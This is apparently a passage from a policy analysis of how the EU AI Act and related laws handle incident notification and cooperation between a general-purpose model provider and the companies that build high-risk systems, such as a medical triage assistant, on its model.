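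The article is less clear about which suppliers it covers. It exempts those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. So if Company M gave its model away under such a licence, it would still need an agreement with Company S, which it may never have heard of. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider about the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they had accepted such a use.

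Schnurr's reading would protect a small supplier from duties it couldn't have foreseen. But it would also exclude most open models, because a company that downloads one rarely negotiates a contract about its own product. The legislators deliberately kept open-source general-purpose models within Article 25(4), and under this reading that decision would have little effect.

Another difficulty is that Company S may have no contract with Company M if it buys the model through a cloud platform. Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts. This is practical but can be slow. If the platform takes three days to forward a question, Company M takes three to answer and the platform takes three to return the answer, nine of the ten days allowed for reporting a death will have passed. An agreement could avoid this delay by naming an emergency contact at Company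 M.

The Act also doesn't specify what happens if a supplier withholds information it should have shared, as Meyers and colleagues point out.

### The search for standard terms

The legislators expected that companies might need help with these agreements. The European Commission's *Recital 90* page says that the Commission could recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between high-risk system providers and their suppliers. The Commission doesn't seem to have published any yet.

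Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the nearest official texts, two sets of template clauses published in March 2025 for public bodies that buy AI systems. One set covers high-risk systems and the other covers the rest. A public hospital could use them when it buys from Company S, but they weren't written for Company S's purchase from Company M. The European Commission (2025) calls the high-risk set a working document that doesn't reflect its official position.

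Lawyers have also drafted their own terms. SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) includes a clause on third parties that supply providers, and others on suspending and ending a contract. But these are only templates, and negotiated contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many model providers already promise help after an incident.

System providers seem to want such promises. Schnurr says they are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk duties. He expects some model providers to offer help because it will attract customers, but he warns that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when it is most needed. A promise of help is a selling point for Company M, but keeping that promise after an incident could produce evidence against the company.

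### Documentation and reports to the model provider

Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give companies that intend to build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and to keep that information up to date. Unlike Article 25(4), it applies whether or not the customer's product is high-risk. Open-source models below the cut-off are exempt.

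The duty to update could help Company T. If Company M learns that its model often underrates certain heart attacks, there is a good argument that the documentation should now mention this limitation. But the article sets no deadline and doesn't require Company M to tell existing customers about the change, so Company T would have to reread the document and notice the new line.

Article 25(2) is more specific. It applies when one company turns another's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, and it requires the original provider to tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and, where relevant, to give it targeted access for testing. A provider that supplies only a model doesn't have this duty, although its customers need much the same information.

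The Code of Practice deals with reports in the other direction, from customers to model providers. Its suggested monitoring methods include collecting feedback from users and talking regularly with those affected. Measure 9.1 also calls on signatories to make it easier for system providers, users and others to report serious incidents, either to the model provider or to the authorities. The measure gives Company S a way to report incidents but doesn't require it to do so. It is also part of the Code's chapter for systemic-risk models, so a model provider below the cut-off doesn't need to offer a way to report.

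### Two EU laws that already require notice

Two other EU laws require companies to tell each other about problems. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that as well.

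Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information passes in the opposite direction. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the hospital would normally be the controller and Company S its processor. Under Article 33(2), a processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. The controller then normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Any further processor, such as Company M, must accept the same data protection obligations by contract, so news of a leak at Company M should reach the hospital.

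| | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(6) | GDPR, Article 33(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells whom | The product's manufacturer tells the component's maker | The processor tells the controller |
| What triggers the duty | Identifying a vulnerability in the component | Becoming aware of a personal data breach |
| Deadline | None in this paragraph | Without undue delay |
| In application | From 11 December 2027 | Since 25 May 2018 |
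| Matching link in the triage case | Company S to Company M | Company M to Company S |

Neither law would cover the low urgency rating. A vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a personal data breach is a failure of security. Nobody attacked the triage assistant, and no data leaked. The Act also excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device regulation, and the assistant may be one of them.

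The Cyber Resilience Act's trigger would also need to change. The Act requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability in a component once it has identified it, so the manufacturer already knows where the problem is. Company S may need Company M's help to find out whether the model was at fault, so it would be better to require notice once Company S reasonably suspects that it was.

The GDPR's trigger is more suitable, because a processor doesn't have to find out who caused the breach before giving notice. But a processor can often detect a breach in its own systems, whereas Company M usually can't tell that a medical answer was wrong. The GDPR also protects only those whose data the breach affected. A similar rule for AI would have to cover customers whose products share the fault but haven't yet harmed anyone.

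Even so, these laws weaken the argument that requiring one company to notify another is too burdensome in principle. Neither duty depends on how much computing power a supplier used, and the GDPR's duty applies to small processors as well as large ones. Legislators have also found ways to make overlapping laws work together. For example, the European Union confirms in recital 19 of the Digital Omnibus that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

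### A general duty to cooperate

Meyers and colleagues propose a broader rule that would make every company in the chain responsible for ensuring that all of them have the information they need to meet their obligations and resolve incidents quickly. The AI Office would explain what to share, perhaps with more detail for particular sectors, and publish standard procedures. New bodies or mechanisms would settle disputes.

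Because the rule wouldn't depend on fixed roles, it could cover a cloud platform, or a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, without a new article for each. But it is too vague to enforce. Company M can't make sure that every other company has the information it needs if M doesn't know who has downloaded its model. The rule would work better with a few specific duties, such as giving notice of a suspected fault and answering within a set time.

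Dispute resolution would also have to be fast. A ruling six months after the patient's death wouldn't help Company S meet its reporting deadline or protect Company T's callers. A regulator could immediately order the companies to preserve their records, then decide later how much they had to disclose.

Schnurr's paper is more cautious than the earlier one he co-wrote. Meyers and colleagues ask what legislators should do, while Schnurr mainly interprets existing law and wants to avoid imposing high-risk duties on ordinary digital suppliers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series that includes his paper, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the content. OpenAI has gone further in public. According to LawAI, it has called for common global standards for incident reporting and published a framework for voluntarily sharing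 some information.

### Shared databases and earlier notice

A shared database could warn Company T even if Company M didn't know Company T existed. Meyers and colleagues want the industry to build one, and suggest that the Commission could step in if it doesn't. They would base it partly on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives each publicly known security flaw its own identifier. With a similar system for AI, Company T could search for its model version and find the heart-attack problem under a single identifier, however many companies had reported it.

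Public databases of AI incidents exist, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Outsiders can record that a patient died after a chatbot gave bad advice, but they seldom know which version of which model was involved. The databases also lack support from companies and governments. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, for example, come from civil society. Wei and Heim contrast this with a US database of dam failures, which draws on government programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections.

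Regulators could also pass on what they learn. LawAI notes that California law lets the authorities share incident reports with several parts of government, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. A regulator is much less useful if it can't warn other companies about the incidents reported to it.

Another option is to require Company S to send Company M a short notice at the same time as it reports to the authority, so that Company M can keep logs it would otherwise delete. The notice would have to make clear that the cause was still unknown. Company M would also have to keep the old model version available for testing, since the early warning would otherwise give it a chance to replace the evidence.

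### Protecting companies that report

Companies may be reluctant to share information if it could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim explain that a voluntary reporting system won't work if reporters fear penalties. They say that learning from incidents and punishing those responsible often require different systems, and suggest that governments might need both.

Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI also considers a safe harbour, which would protect companies from sanctions if they report incidents, as in aviation. In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. In LawAI's milder version, the AI Office would say that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring them instead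 of sanctioning them.

The AI Office's approach may already reduce the fear of fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough. But the office can change this enforcement policy, and the policy does not protect Company S, whose regulator is a national authority.

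A good safe harbour would be narrow. It could stop an authority from fining Company S on the basis of a prompt and honest notice, but still let the authority punish the company for ignoring earlier deaths or destroying records. The patient's family should also keep the right to sue for compensation, because without it they would gain nothing from the companies being more open with each other.

### Objections to sharing more

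Company M may fear losing trade secrets, since an investigation could touch on training data or security weaknesses. But most questions are much narrower. Company S mainly needs to know whether the model changed before the death and whether other customers have seen the same error. For more sensitive material, Schnurr suggests having a regulator or trusted third party check the information and pass on only its conclusion. He acknowledges that sending information to a regulator instead of the customer would need further guidance, because Article 25(4) requires suppliers to help the customer. The Act's trade secret protection in Article 25(5) also mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3, not paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting mistake worth correcting, since recital 88 protects suppliers' secrets more generally.

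Competition law is a fair concern when rivals exchange information, but a description of a model fault doesn't reveal prices or sales plans, and a database could leave out customers' names. Meyers and colleagues propose clear guidelines and an assurance that companies following them won't break competition law. Company S also needs protection, because Company M could use an incident notice to improve a rival triage product. A rule that Company M may use the notice only for safety would help, though breaches would be hard to prove.

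The first notice does not need to contain personal data. Company S could send the model version, the date and an invented patient case that triggers the same error. If only the original case reproduces the fault, removing the patient's name may not make it anonymous, because an unusual set of symptoms can identify someone. Sharing the case would be easier to justify under the GDPR if the law required it, but health data would still need additional safeguards.

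Fear of being sued is harder to address, because a notice could become evidence in court. But staying silent may not protect the companies much. The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and the maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the product. A company that knew of a fault and said nothing might also look worse than one that gave a warning.

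If companies forwarded every report, the number of notices could become a problem. Suppose Company M has 1,000 customers, each of which reports one suspected fault a year. If Company M sent every report to all the other customers, it would send 999,000 notices. If it checked the reports first and found five faults that could cause serious harm, it would send 5,000, or five to each customer. Company M is in the best position to check the reports because it can compare them.

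Schnurr similarly worries that too many speculative requests for help could delay answers to important ones. He suggests letting suppliers ask customers to justify their requests. That seems reasonable as long as Company S doesn't have to prove its case before it gets an answer.

### Keeping the savings of the cut-off

As in the earlier cost example, a duty to answer requests would keep most of the cut-off's savings. The Act already comes close to imposing one. Under Article 53(3), all providers of general-purpose models, including those below the cut-off and those with open-source models, must cooperate as necessary with the Commission and the national authorities. An authority investigating the patient's death can therefore question Company M, even though Company M had no duty to report the death. A new duty would let Company S ask the same questions directly. This should take Company M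 little more work than answering the authority, and it would save everyone time.

Answering requests wouldn't protect Company T, which has no reason to ask. Protecting it would require two small additions. Company S would have to tell Company M when it suspected that the model had contributed to a serious incident, and Company M would have to warn its other customers if it found a fault that could cause similar harm. Company M could email its API customers. If the model is downloadable, it could post the warning where people download it, which would miss some users but take almost no effort.

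The main expense would be testing whether the fault was real, and a small provider might struggle to pay for many such tests. Limiting the duty to serious incidents would help. The duty could also tempt Company M to leave a suspicion untested, to avoid confirming a fault it would have to warn about. A deadline would reduce that temptation. If Company M hadn't ruled out the fault within, say, 30 days, it would have to tell its customers that the question was still open.
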